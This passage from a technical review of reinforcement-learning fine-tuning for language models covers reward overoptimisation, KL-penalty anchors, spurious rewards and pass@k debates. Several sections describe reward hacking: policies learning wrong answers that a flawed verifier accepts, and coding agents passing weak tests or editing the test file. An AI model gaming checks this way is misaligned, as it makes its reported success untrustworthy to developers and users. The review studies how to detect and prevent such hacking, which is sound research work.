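To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true objective and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The slow, logarithmic growth is well supported, but its exact form is less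 certain. √(log M) fit clearly better than log M only for the two larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels. Adding noise that changed a third of the labels didn't alter the trend. The team also simulated the optimal policy π* by reweighting sampled answers and got similar results, but they did not train any policy with reinforcement learning.

Their theory also helps explain the fall in quality. Suppose the reward for each answer is the best estimate of its true quality given the comparisons. The policy's average true quality then equals its average measured reward, so optimising harder can make quality level off but cannot lower it. Quality falls only if the reward model overrates answers that the comparisons provide little information about.

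### The same failure without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is still subject to overoptimisation, even though it does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

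As β fell and the models moved further from the reference, the share of comparisons they won rose and then dropped. When β was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model declined almost at once, and IPO was the least affected of the three methods. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the training accuracy on preference pairs was much related to the win rate, so they were of little use for predicting the decline. Penalising length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

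Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula is right. The true objective is also less well controlled than in the earlier experiments, because people supplied the training preferences and GPT-4 judged the results. Some of the decline could therefore reflect differences between human preferences and GPT-4's judgments.

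Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the DPO loss does not determine how much probability a policy gives to answers outside the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the reference policy finds equally probable. The data contain one comparison in which answer 1 beats answer 2 and one in which answer 2 beats answer 1. Any policy that gives these two answers equal probability then minimizes the loss. A policy can do this by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each 1% and the third answer 98%, although nobody has judged the third answer. Real preference data cover only a tiny share of possible answers. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

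### A verifier with planted errors

A verifier can also reward some wrong answers by mistake. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues built a task small enough that they could calculate the exact effect of such errors. The 64 prompts are multiplications of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers are the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The policy is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, and they computed its probability for every answer to every prompt throughout training.

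For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer, which isn't correct for any of the 64 prompts. The team varied how many prompts share the same wrong answer, from one to all 64. The verifier's error rate stays the same because it always accepts one wrong answer per prompt.

Before reinforcement learning, supervised training gave the model an accuracy of 44% and planted a small probability of the accepted wrong answers. The main measure is the hack fraction, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. It started at 0.128, and by the filter property it would have the same value at the optimum for any positive β.

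Li and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, ten times for each condition. They chose the smallest step size whose final verifier reward was within 0.001 of the best, as a developer without access to the truth might. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one prompt, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 and accuracy reached 97%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all prompts, the hack fraction averaged 0.160 and accuracy reached 84%.

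These two conditions clearly differ, but it is unclear whether the rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is real. Its standard error is 0.050, and the ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56. The median was 0.11, below the starting value, and the average would also be 0.11 without the worst run.

### How prompts influence each other

The difference arises because all prompts share the same weights. Suppose the wrong answer is 17, and the verifier accepts it for 7 × 8 but not for 6 × 9. Answering 17 to 7 × 8 earns a reward, so training makes 17 more probable, while answering 17 to 6 × 9 earns nothing, so training makes it less probable. The model produces 17 through much of the same computation in both cases, so each update also affects the other prompt. If the verifier accepts 17 for one prompt and rejects it for 63, the updates from the 63 can outweigh the update from the one. If it accepts 17 for all 64,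 the updates reinforce each other. Correct answers get little of this reinforcement because they mostly differ from prompt to prompt.

A short calculation gives the direction of the combined push. If a prompt's pass rate is V, an accepted answer scores 1 − V above average and a rejected one scores V below it. Let s be the share of the wrong answer's total probability that falls on prompts that accept it. If all prompts have the same pass rate and influence each other equally, the push is proportional to:

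s(1 − V) − (1 − s)V = s − V

Training therefore makes the wrong answer more probable while s is greater than the pass rate. The pass rate in this task starts at about 0.475 and rises, so an answer with s = 0.6 would gain probability until the pass rate reached 0.6 and then lose it. This is only a rough guide. A more detailed version of the formula, which uses the measured influence between prompts, predicted the right direction for 70% of the individual prompts tested, and it leaves out effects about as large as those it includes.

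To check that shared weights were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, starting from the same weights and trained for the same number of steps. The number of prompts sharing the wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when all prompts accepted it, the hack fraction fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 96%.

The starting model also matters because it determines s. In the main test, supervised training had concentrated each wrong answer on the prompts that would later accept it. Another test used a starting model that gave a wrong answer with about the same probability on every prompt, and changed only which prompts accepted it. Training then suppressed the answer even when half of the prompts accepted it.

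### Step size and the KL penalty

The learning rate sets the step size, which can determine whether training removes a wrong answer or makes it more common. The table shows the average change in the hack fraction at each fixed learning rate.

| Learning rate | Change, accepted on one prompt | Change, accepted on all prompts | Final verifier reward, accepted on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
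| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |
| 0.03 | +0.331 | +0.651 | 0.319 (diverged) |

When the verifier accepts the wrong answer on every prompt, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 both reach a perfect reward, but at 0.003 most accepted answers are wrong. A developer watching only the reward couldn't tell these runs apart. With GRPO, which samples answers instead of using exact probabilities, the change ranged from −0.103 when the verifier accepts the wrong answer on one prompt to +0.663 when it does so on all of them.

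A KL penalty pulled the hack fraction back towards its starting value, whether or not that was an improvement. When the verifier accepted wrong answers on one prompt, a β of 0.3 cancelled a useful fall of 0.104 in the hack fraction and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. Some of that loss probably comes from answers that the verifier rejects, since the penalty also preserves those. At this β, the optimal policy passes only 54% of the time on a prompt where the starting model passes 4%.

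It is unclear whether the same mechanism matters in large language models, because here the network is tiny and the shared error is one identical string that the team planted in advance. In a coding task, the nearest equivalent might be editing the test file, which works on every problem, whereas exploiting a weak test works only on the problem that has it. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why some studies find that reinforcement learning amplifies reward hacking while others find that it only preserves what the base model already did, but they have not tested this.

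### Two ways to repair the verifier

In a final experiment, the verifier began with both kinds of error. It accepted one wrong answer on all 64 prompts, and each prompt also had its own wrong answer that the verifier accepted only there. One patch made the verifier reject the shared wrong answer, and the other made it reject the 64 separate ones. Each patch eliminated 64 errors, so the two would score the same in an audit that counts errors.

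At a learning rate of 0.003, accuracy after training was 38 percentage points higher with the patch that removed the shared error than with the other patch. At 0.001, the rate chosen by the team's selection rule, the gap was 8 points (98.7% against 90.9%). The gap was 6 points for a control policy with separate parameters for each prompt, where prompts cannot influence each other. Sharing parameters across prompts therefore accounts for roughly 32 of the 38 points at 0.003, but only about 2 of the 8 at 0.001, which is too few to distinguish from zero. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in all conditions, so it would not have shown which patch worked better.

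## Comparison runs: the anchor weakened, removed or moved

Li and colleagues calculated the exact effect of an anchor in a tiny transformer, but nobody can do this for language models of practical size. Researchers instead train the same starting policy with different anchors and compare the results on held-out problems. A fixed reference policy often slows learning, and training without one sometimes collapses. It is hard to say how often either happens, because many of the comparisons change other settings along with the anchor.

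### Removing the penalty

There is less reason to penalize distance from the reference when the reward comes from an answer checker, because a checker, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less reliable as the policy moves away. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run the reference policy on every response. Two variants of GRPO published in 2025, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, drop it for reasoning tasks. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, write that others gradually followed DAPO in dropping the penalty because it restricts performance.

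Comparing DAPO with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty, because DAPO also makes other changes. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists three: DAPO averages the loss over all tokens, raises the upper clipping limit, and discards prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

In a cleaner test, *SAGE* trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with and without the penalty. The table gives averages over three sets of competition-style problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

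| Version | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with the usual penalty | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with the reversed penalty | 26.5% | 72.7% |

Removing the penalty raised the training reward but lowered both test scores by about one point. *SAGE* calls this severe overfitting, which is too strong for such a small drop. On the individual problem sets, the standard deviation across five seeds was often larger than this drop, and pass@1 on one set rose slightly without the penalty. Removing the penalty therefore seems to have made little difference to accuracy on new problems.

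These runs also used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This may have restrained the policy even without a penalty. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) trained all the weights of their models and found that they needed a small positive β to prevent collapse. But Lambert shows a run with β = 0, starting directly from the base model OLMo-2-7B, that did not collapse. The reward rose over about a million sampled responses, while the KL divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated.

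The method in *SAGE* keeps the penalty but reshapes the reference policy. It raised pass@1 to 28.4% and pass@256 to 72.9%. A control that perturbed the reference at random reached 26.7% and 72.2%, so about half of the gain in pass@256 over ordinary GRPO may not depend on where the policy is uncertain.

### Agents that take many turns

*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to do tasks in a computer terminal, such as repairing a software package or extracting text from an image. The main run started from Qwen 3.5 9B and lasted 500 steps, each with 8 tasks and 32 attempts per task. Each attempt allowed up to 64 tool calls, and samples could come from a policy up to four versions old. The team used DPPO to limit distance from the sampling policy and set β to 0.

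Lambert, a co-author, says the team chose β = 0 because a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. He gives neither the coefficient nor the size of either effect, so it is unclear whether another value would have been a better compromise. The team's method of choosing a final model also favours β = 0. They tested checkpoints every 100 steps and kept the one with the best score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks. A collapse after the best checkpoint therefore doesn't affect the final model, and a penalty that only makes the collapse less severe has little benefit.

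Without the penalty, the model's score rose from 49.4% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite and from 20.5% to 29.6% on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. However, Ivison and colleagues report that runs often collapsed after 300 steps. They made training more stable with three changes that did not involve the reference policy. They computed the model's output layer at higher precision, which reduced the mismatch between the sampling and training software. They also increased the number of attempts per task and made the isolated environments in which the agents work more reliable. With this last change, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000. An environment that fails at random can cause good work to be scored as a failure, and a penalty on distance from the reference policy cannot correct that error.

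This fits the earlier finding that instability grew beyond ten turns and was absent below five. During training, the model took about 25 to 30 turns per task, so software mismatches and environment failures could accumulate over many turns.

Training without an anchor also makes the quality of the verifier more important. Another language model checked the team's original 14,601 tasks and judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to ensure a correct solution and another 10.9% exposed the answer. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 59.8% to 65.6%. The repairs removed opportunities for reward hacking and, unlike a penalty, did not risk holding back legitimate solutions.

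### When the penalty is too weak or too strong

Huang and colleagues tested whether a penalty can help a run recover once its accuracy has started to fall. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO. After 140 steps, the training reward kept rising but accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, began to drop. They returned to the best checkpoint and continued training with different values of β, using that checkpoint as the reference policy.

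| β | Accuracy on AIME 2024 after resuming |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fell almost at once |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | Improved briefly, then fell |
| 1.0 | Stayed stable but stopped improving |

These runs isolate the penalty's effect well because they share the same starting weights, data and algorithm. They cover only one model and one small test, although the team averaged results over 32 answers to each problem. The choice of reference also mattered, as accuracy fell quickly when the team used the original base model.

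Their explanation is that the usual KL penalty does little to stop a policy from abandoning good methods. Suppose the reference policy uses ten methods of solving a problem, each with probability 0.1. One is a shortcut that works on the training problems but not on new ones. If the policy uses only the shortcut, its KL divergence from the reference is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.0023, so even a tiny advantage on the training problems outweighs it. At β = 1.0 the penalty is 2.3, which is more than any gain in reward from a pass/fail verifier. But a penalty this strong also prevents useful changes of the same size.

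Measurements after 100 further steps support part of this account. A higher β sharply reduced KL(π || π_ref), but KL(π_ref || π), which is more sensitive to answers the policy has stopped producing, fell much more slowly.

The direction of the divergence cannot be the whole explanation, though. The main runs used k3 in the loss, which at each token has the gradient of the reversed penalty. Runs with k2, which has the gradient of the usual penalty, had similar results. A more likely cause is that both estimators are computed only on text the policy writes. Once the policy has stopped using a method, its samples almost never contain an example that could bring the method back.

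The remedy in *ARMOR* is to sample from the reference policy as well. In each group of 16 answers to a problem, 15 come from the policy and one comes from the reference, which gets up to four attempts to produce a correct answer. This adds about 25% to the cost of sampling. The method also replaces the KL penalty with a different clipping ratio:

(α π + (1 − α) π_ref) / (α π_old + (1 − α) π_ref)

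Here π_old is the sampling policy, and α is 15/16 for this model. If a token has a probability of 0.001 under π_old and 0.5 under the reference policy, ordinary clipping with an upper limit of 1.28 would let its probability rise to 0.00128, while the new ratio allows a rise to about 0.0106. The policy can therefore recover a step much faster when it has almost stopped using that step but the reference still uses it.

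With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.6% to 45.8% over another 200 steps. Qwen3-8B-Base's average rose from 45.6% to 54.3% in 220 steps. Pass@16 also rose by about 2 points in each model, so the gain in accuracy did not come from giving up alternative answers. Adding correct answers from the reference kept training stable but led to a lower peak. The new ratio alone raised the peak, but training still collapsed later.

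### Resetting the reference

If a fixed reference policy holds back a long run, a developer can replace it with the current policy every so often:

π_ref ← π, after every τ training steps

*ProRL* (2025) trains for a long time with a KL penalty and repeatedly resets the reference policy to a copy of the current policy. Immediately after a reset, the KL divergence is zero and the penalty has no effect, so the policy can move away from the new reference as freely as it moved away from the first. The paper claims that its model learned to solve problems that the base model could not, but others dispute this.

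The formula for the optimal policy gives the cumulative effect. Suppose that training reaches the optimum before every reset. The first stage multiplies the original reference probabilities by exp(r/β), and so does every later stage. After K stages, the policy is:

π_K(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(K r(x, y)/β)

This is exactly the policy a single stage would reach with coefficient β/K. In the earlier example, the reference policy solves a problem 30% of the time. Four stages at β = 2 raise this to 76%, the same as one stage at β = 0.5. The policy stays within about 0.03 nats of its current reference throughout, but ends up 0.45 nats from the original one. A developer who tracks only the divergence from the current reference would miss most of the movement.

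With enough resets, the penalty no longer limits how far the policy can move from the original reference. This does little harm if the verifier is accurate, because the policy then approaches the original reference with its wrong answers removed. With a flawed reward model, each reset builds the errors learned so far into the new reference. The policy can then pass the peak in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured, even though it stays close to its current reference at every stage.

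Training rarely reaches the optimum between resets, so the timing of resets matters. In the runs of Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached higher accuracy when they reset the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps than when they left it fixed. For Qwen3-8B-Base, resetting at every step produced fast early gains but a later decline. Stopping the resets after 110 or 180 steps kept the gains and prevented the decline. These runs suggest that a reference reset at every step stops working as an anchor, but they are only indirect evidence about resetting a KL penalty, because their reference supplied sample answers and entered the clipping ratio.

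### A reference that follows slowly

Zhang and Ba move the reference gradually instead of in jumps. Its weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights:

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

They set β to 0.001 and recommend η = 0.99 with an update every ten training steps. At this rate, the reference remains mostly the starting model in a short run. The starting weights make up about 74% of the average after 300 steps, 37% after 1,000 and 5% after 3,000.

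Their analysis explains how such a reference limits the policy. Suppose the reward keeps pushing the weights in one direction with a constant gradient g, and the learning rate is α. Let λ measure how fast the KL divergence curves upward in that direction. If the average updates at every step, the gap between the policy's weights and the reference's weights settles at:

αg / (1 − η + αβλ)

With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the gap is 50αg, which is how far the policy would move in 50 steps without a penalty. The reference closes 1% of the gap at each step, so both models keep moving at 0.5αg per step, half the unpenalised speed. Setting η to 1 would fix the reference, and the policy would come to rest 100αg from it. A fixed reference therefore limits how far the policy moves in total, while a moving average limits only its speed. If the reward pushes steadily in a harmful direction, the moving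 average delays the damage but does not prevent it.

In the test that best isolates the effect of the moving reference, Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO averaged 31.2% across seven question sets, and adding the moving reference raised this to 34.8%. Zhang and Ba report much larger gains, up to 42.5%, but those runs also use a more precise calculation of the KL divergence. In a separate comparison that used this calculation throughout, η = 0.99 again did better than a fixed reference.

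On competition mathematics, Zhang and Ba's method raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 50.3% to 52.8%, and also raised pass@16. But a moving reference doesn't guarantee good results. WARP, an earlier method that also uses a moving average, scored only 10.6% on the search task. They attribute this to the way WARP penalizes each token for the divergence of all later tokens.

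### A reference that corrects the policy's answers

Ma and colleagues leave the reference policy's weights fixed but use it as an editor. The policy writes an answer a to a prompt x, and the reference policy reads both and writes a corrected version a′, with instructions to copy whatever is already right. If a′ earns a higher reward than a, training adds a loss that teaches the policy to write the correction:

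−c log π(a′|x)

The coefficient c sets the strength of this constraint. The program keeps a correction only if it earns a higher reward than the original. In one coding example, the reference fixed an indexing error that had made the code fail its tests, which raised the reward from −0.3 to 1. The policy already gave the copied text a high probability, so nearly all of the loss came from the tokens after the correction.

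The team first compared three versions of PPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A reward model scored the dialogue runs, which lasted 430 iterations, and program tests scored the coding runs, which lasted 200. With an ordinary KL penalty, the reward levelled off. Without a constraint, it rose and then collapsed. With the editor, it kept rising, and so did the KL divergence from the reference policy.

This comparison probably exaggerates the danger of having no constraint. The team deliberately raised the learning rate until PPO with a default KL penalty began to collapse, then tuned the penalty until training was stable. They made no similar adjustment to the run without a constraint, which might have been stable at a lower learning rate.

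Overoptimisation could also explain the dialogue result, since it too raises both reward and KL divergence, and the training curves contain no independent measure of quality. The editor cannot prevent overoptimisation, because the program keeps only the corrections that score higher. If the policy has found an answer that the reward model overrates, a correction that improves the answer will probably score lower, and the program will discard it.

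In a second test, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct trained for 150 iterations on programming problems and then solved an average of 33.0% of problems on four coding benchmarks, compared with 29.3% after DAPO and 25.2% before training. Training took 26.3 hours, compared with 17.8 for DAPO. This test doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor either. In the coding runs, the editor is given the reward of the original answer and the filter passes only better programs, so the method also supplies the policy with new, improved examples. DAPO normally has no KL penalty, but the baseline's settings list a KL coefficient of 0.01, so some of the gain could come from avoiding that penalty.

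### Choosing an anchor

The best choice of anchor depends most on the kind of reward. With a reward model, a fixed reference close to the reward model's training data is safer, because errors accumulate when the reference moves. With an accurate verifier, a small penalty or none is usually enough, and fixing weak tests is likely to help more than tuning β.

For runs of a few hundred steps, the type of anchor often matters less than regular testing on held-out problems, because the developer can keep the best checkpoint. In longer runs, a fixed reference has more time to limit improvement. Resetting the reference or using a moving average can then help, preferably if the reference stops moving once accuracy on new problems levels off. If the policy has begun to lose methods it could previously use, adding correct answers from an earlier checkpoint is more promising than raising β.

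When agents take many turns or training uses old samples, it matters most to stay close to the sampling policy and remove software mismatches. A small penalty can still make collapses milder, as it did for the terminal agents and in Shah and colleagues' runs with delayed samples. Whether that is worth giving up some reward depends on how serious a failed run would be.

Whichever anchor they choose, developers can keep a copy of the original starting model and regularly measure the policy's divergence from it. Each measurement takes only an extra pass over a sample of responses, and it can reveal gradual drift that developers would miss if they compared the policy only with a reference that is updated during training.

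## Comparison runs: what different starting models allow

Some researchers keep the training method fixed and change the starting policy. The results often differ widely. A reward that raises one model's score by 20 points can leave another's unchanged. These comparisons are the main evidence in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new or only makes its existing abilities more reliable.

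### One attempt or many

The dispute concerns the difference between pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k for large k. Suppose a test has ten problems and a model solves each in 10% of its attempts. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on six problems and lowers it to zero on the other four.

| Attempts per problem (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
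|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 16 | 81% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, but from nine attempts on, the original model solves more problems.

At the optimum of the training objective, no training problem's pass rate falls, because π* raises the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones on every prompt. If pass@k drops on the training problems, the cause must be the training process, not the objective. For example, a batch may contain no correct answer to a hard problem while updates from other problems change the weights that produced its rare solutions.

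To estimate pass@k with less noise, researchers draw n ≥ k answers and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the probability that k answers chosen at random from the n include at least one correct answer. This probability is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers, one of them correct, the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

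### Does training only sharpen the base model?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that, in every model family they tested, the models trained with reinforcement learning were ahead for small k but the base models overtook them as k grew. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters against copies that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. They drew 128 answers per problem on most test sets and 1,024 on two small competition sets. The base models took the lead at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results.

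The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested it on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

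Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes the base model's successful answers more frequent without adding new ones. In one comparison on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at every k.

The evidence that training adds no new abilities is stronger than the evidence that it removes existing ones. When the team compared six training algorithms, the trained models' pass@256 on the new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. A clear loss appeared only with longer training.

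A KL penalty with β = 0.001 did not prevent the loss. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. *SAGE* found a small difference in the opposite direction, so a weak penalty has no consistent effect on how many problems a model can solve.

At large k, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program almost never passes every test by luck. So guessing doesn't explain the main result, though it may exaggerate the base model's lead on AIME.

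The short runs are a more serious limitation, since *ProRL* trained for much longer and reports new abilities. The choice of problems also matters, because Qwen2.5-7B could already solve two thirds of its training problems within 256 attempts. Most of the reward could therefore come from making existing solutions more reliable. Tasks that the starting model fails are a better test of whether training can add abilities.

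### Tasks that the starting model fails

Bansal and colleagues found that the effect of reinforcement learning can depend on whether supervised fine-tuning comes first. On GSM8K, applying reinforcement learning directly to their one-billion-parameter pre-training checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the same checkpoints on one solution per problem, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, narrows the model. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in mathematics runs that began from base models. Those models were much more capable at the start, and many of the pass@k curves for the base and trained models crossed only beyond k = 32.

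A cleaner test uses tasks built from skills the researcher controls. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit, wrapping around after 9. Applying both in that order turns 12345 into 53451. The test problems required two to four operations, and an answer earned a reward only if every intermediate string was right, which made guessing nearly useless. Some starting models had practised only the separate operations, while others had also seen 100 or 300 examples of combinations. All were then trained with GRPO for 150 updates.

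| Starting model | pass@1 before → after | pass@64 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, separate operations only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, separate operations only | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 50.0% |

Both models in the "separate operations only" rows performed each operation almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned to combine them. Before training, Gemma had failed all 9,600 attempts on the test problems. According to the logs, however, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Training turned those rare successes into a method that worked on problems the model had never solved. This is more than sharpening as Yue and colleagues measured it, but training still needed at least one initial success to reward.

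The models did not need to master the separate skills first. Some had seen the second operation only inside 300 examples of combinations and almost always failed to perform it alone. But they occasionally solved a whole problem, which allowed reinforcement learning to raise their pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%.

Researchers have several ways to supply the first success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of synthetic programming problems and observed grokking, a sudden jump in performance after a long period of little progress. Partial credit can also help, as it did for Clay and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve and adds guidance from a teacher for them. Pass@1 and pass@256 then rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Because a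 teacher introduced the new methods, this result is compatible with the claim that reinforcement learning alone mostly sharpens abilities the model already has.

Changing the model's input can matter as much as changing the starting model. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles in two ways. One version received the original puzzle and the list of moves so far, while the other received the current board. After training, the first version's accuracy was 2.5% on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and 0.2% on Futoshiki, a number puzzle. The second version reached 76.1% and 75.0%, with help from a separate model that kept track of the board. Even so, a very low score after ordinary training does not prove that a model can't learn the task from its starting weights.

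### Random and wrong rewards

If training mainly brings out existing habits, even a useless reward might improve a model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several reward rules. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 49.4%.

| Answers that earn a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
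|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers selected at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Answers in the requested box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards usually helped Llama and OLMo models little, and made some of them worse. Correct rewards also worked clearly better than the others for Qwen on AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data. The other rewards changed Qwen's accuracy on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

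Shao and colleagues attribute much of Qwen's gain to a habit of writing Python code that it learned in pre-training. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of the model's answers contained code, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have produced about half of the gain, raising the overall score to 59.5%. Making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4% without any training.

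Random rewards should have no average effect, because they push each answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues trace the direction of the effect they saw to PPO-style clipping. Suppose the sampling policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the clipping limit ε is 0.2. Clipping blocks further decreases once the probability falls below 0.72, but it would block increases only above 1.08, which a probability can't reach. Clipping therefore removes some downward pushes on common tokens but no upward ones, so those tokens become more common. Without clipping, the team saw no consistent improvement, and runs with different random seeds rose or fell by chance. They left the full mechanism open in their original paper, but present this clipping bias as the explanation in their February 2026 revision.

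Other researchers suspect that the model had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, summarises the evidence. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new, uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that useless rewards activate memorised answers.

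Part of the gain may also come from a baseline score that is too low. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) shows that applying the official chat template, the standard markup around a prompt, sharply lowers the base model's score. Training can then appear to improve the model's mathematical ability when it is partly teaching the model to handle the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several papers, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the score its starting model gets with ordinary prompting.

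No single explanation covers every result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that the clipping bias is large enough to explain the gains, and reports gains outside the Qwen family. It argues that random rewards do less harm to stronger models because more of their answers are correct. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) challenges that account with two OLMo-2 checkpoints only 5 billion training tokens apart. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed, so answer quality can't be the only cause.

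The safest lesson for comparing training methods is to test more than one model family and use problems newer than the model. *SAGE* and some runs in *ARMOR* also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A gain of a few points on that model is weak evidence for the method unless it also appears elsewhere.

### Problems that stay unlearned

A first success is often necessary but not always enough for a model to learn a problem. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. They call such a problem unlearnable if the model answers it correctly at least once during training but still solves it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce noise, they counted only problems that met this definition in all three runs.

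| Outcome | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No correct answer in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The percentages are shares of the initially hard problems. The remaining problems did not fall into the same group every time.

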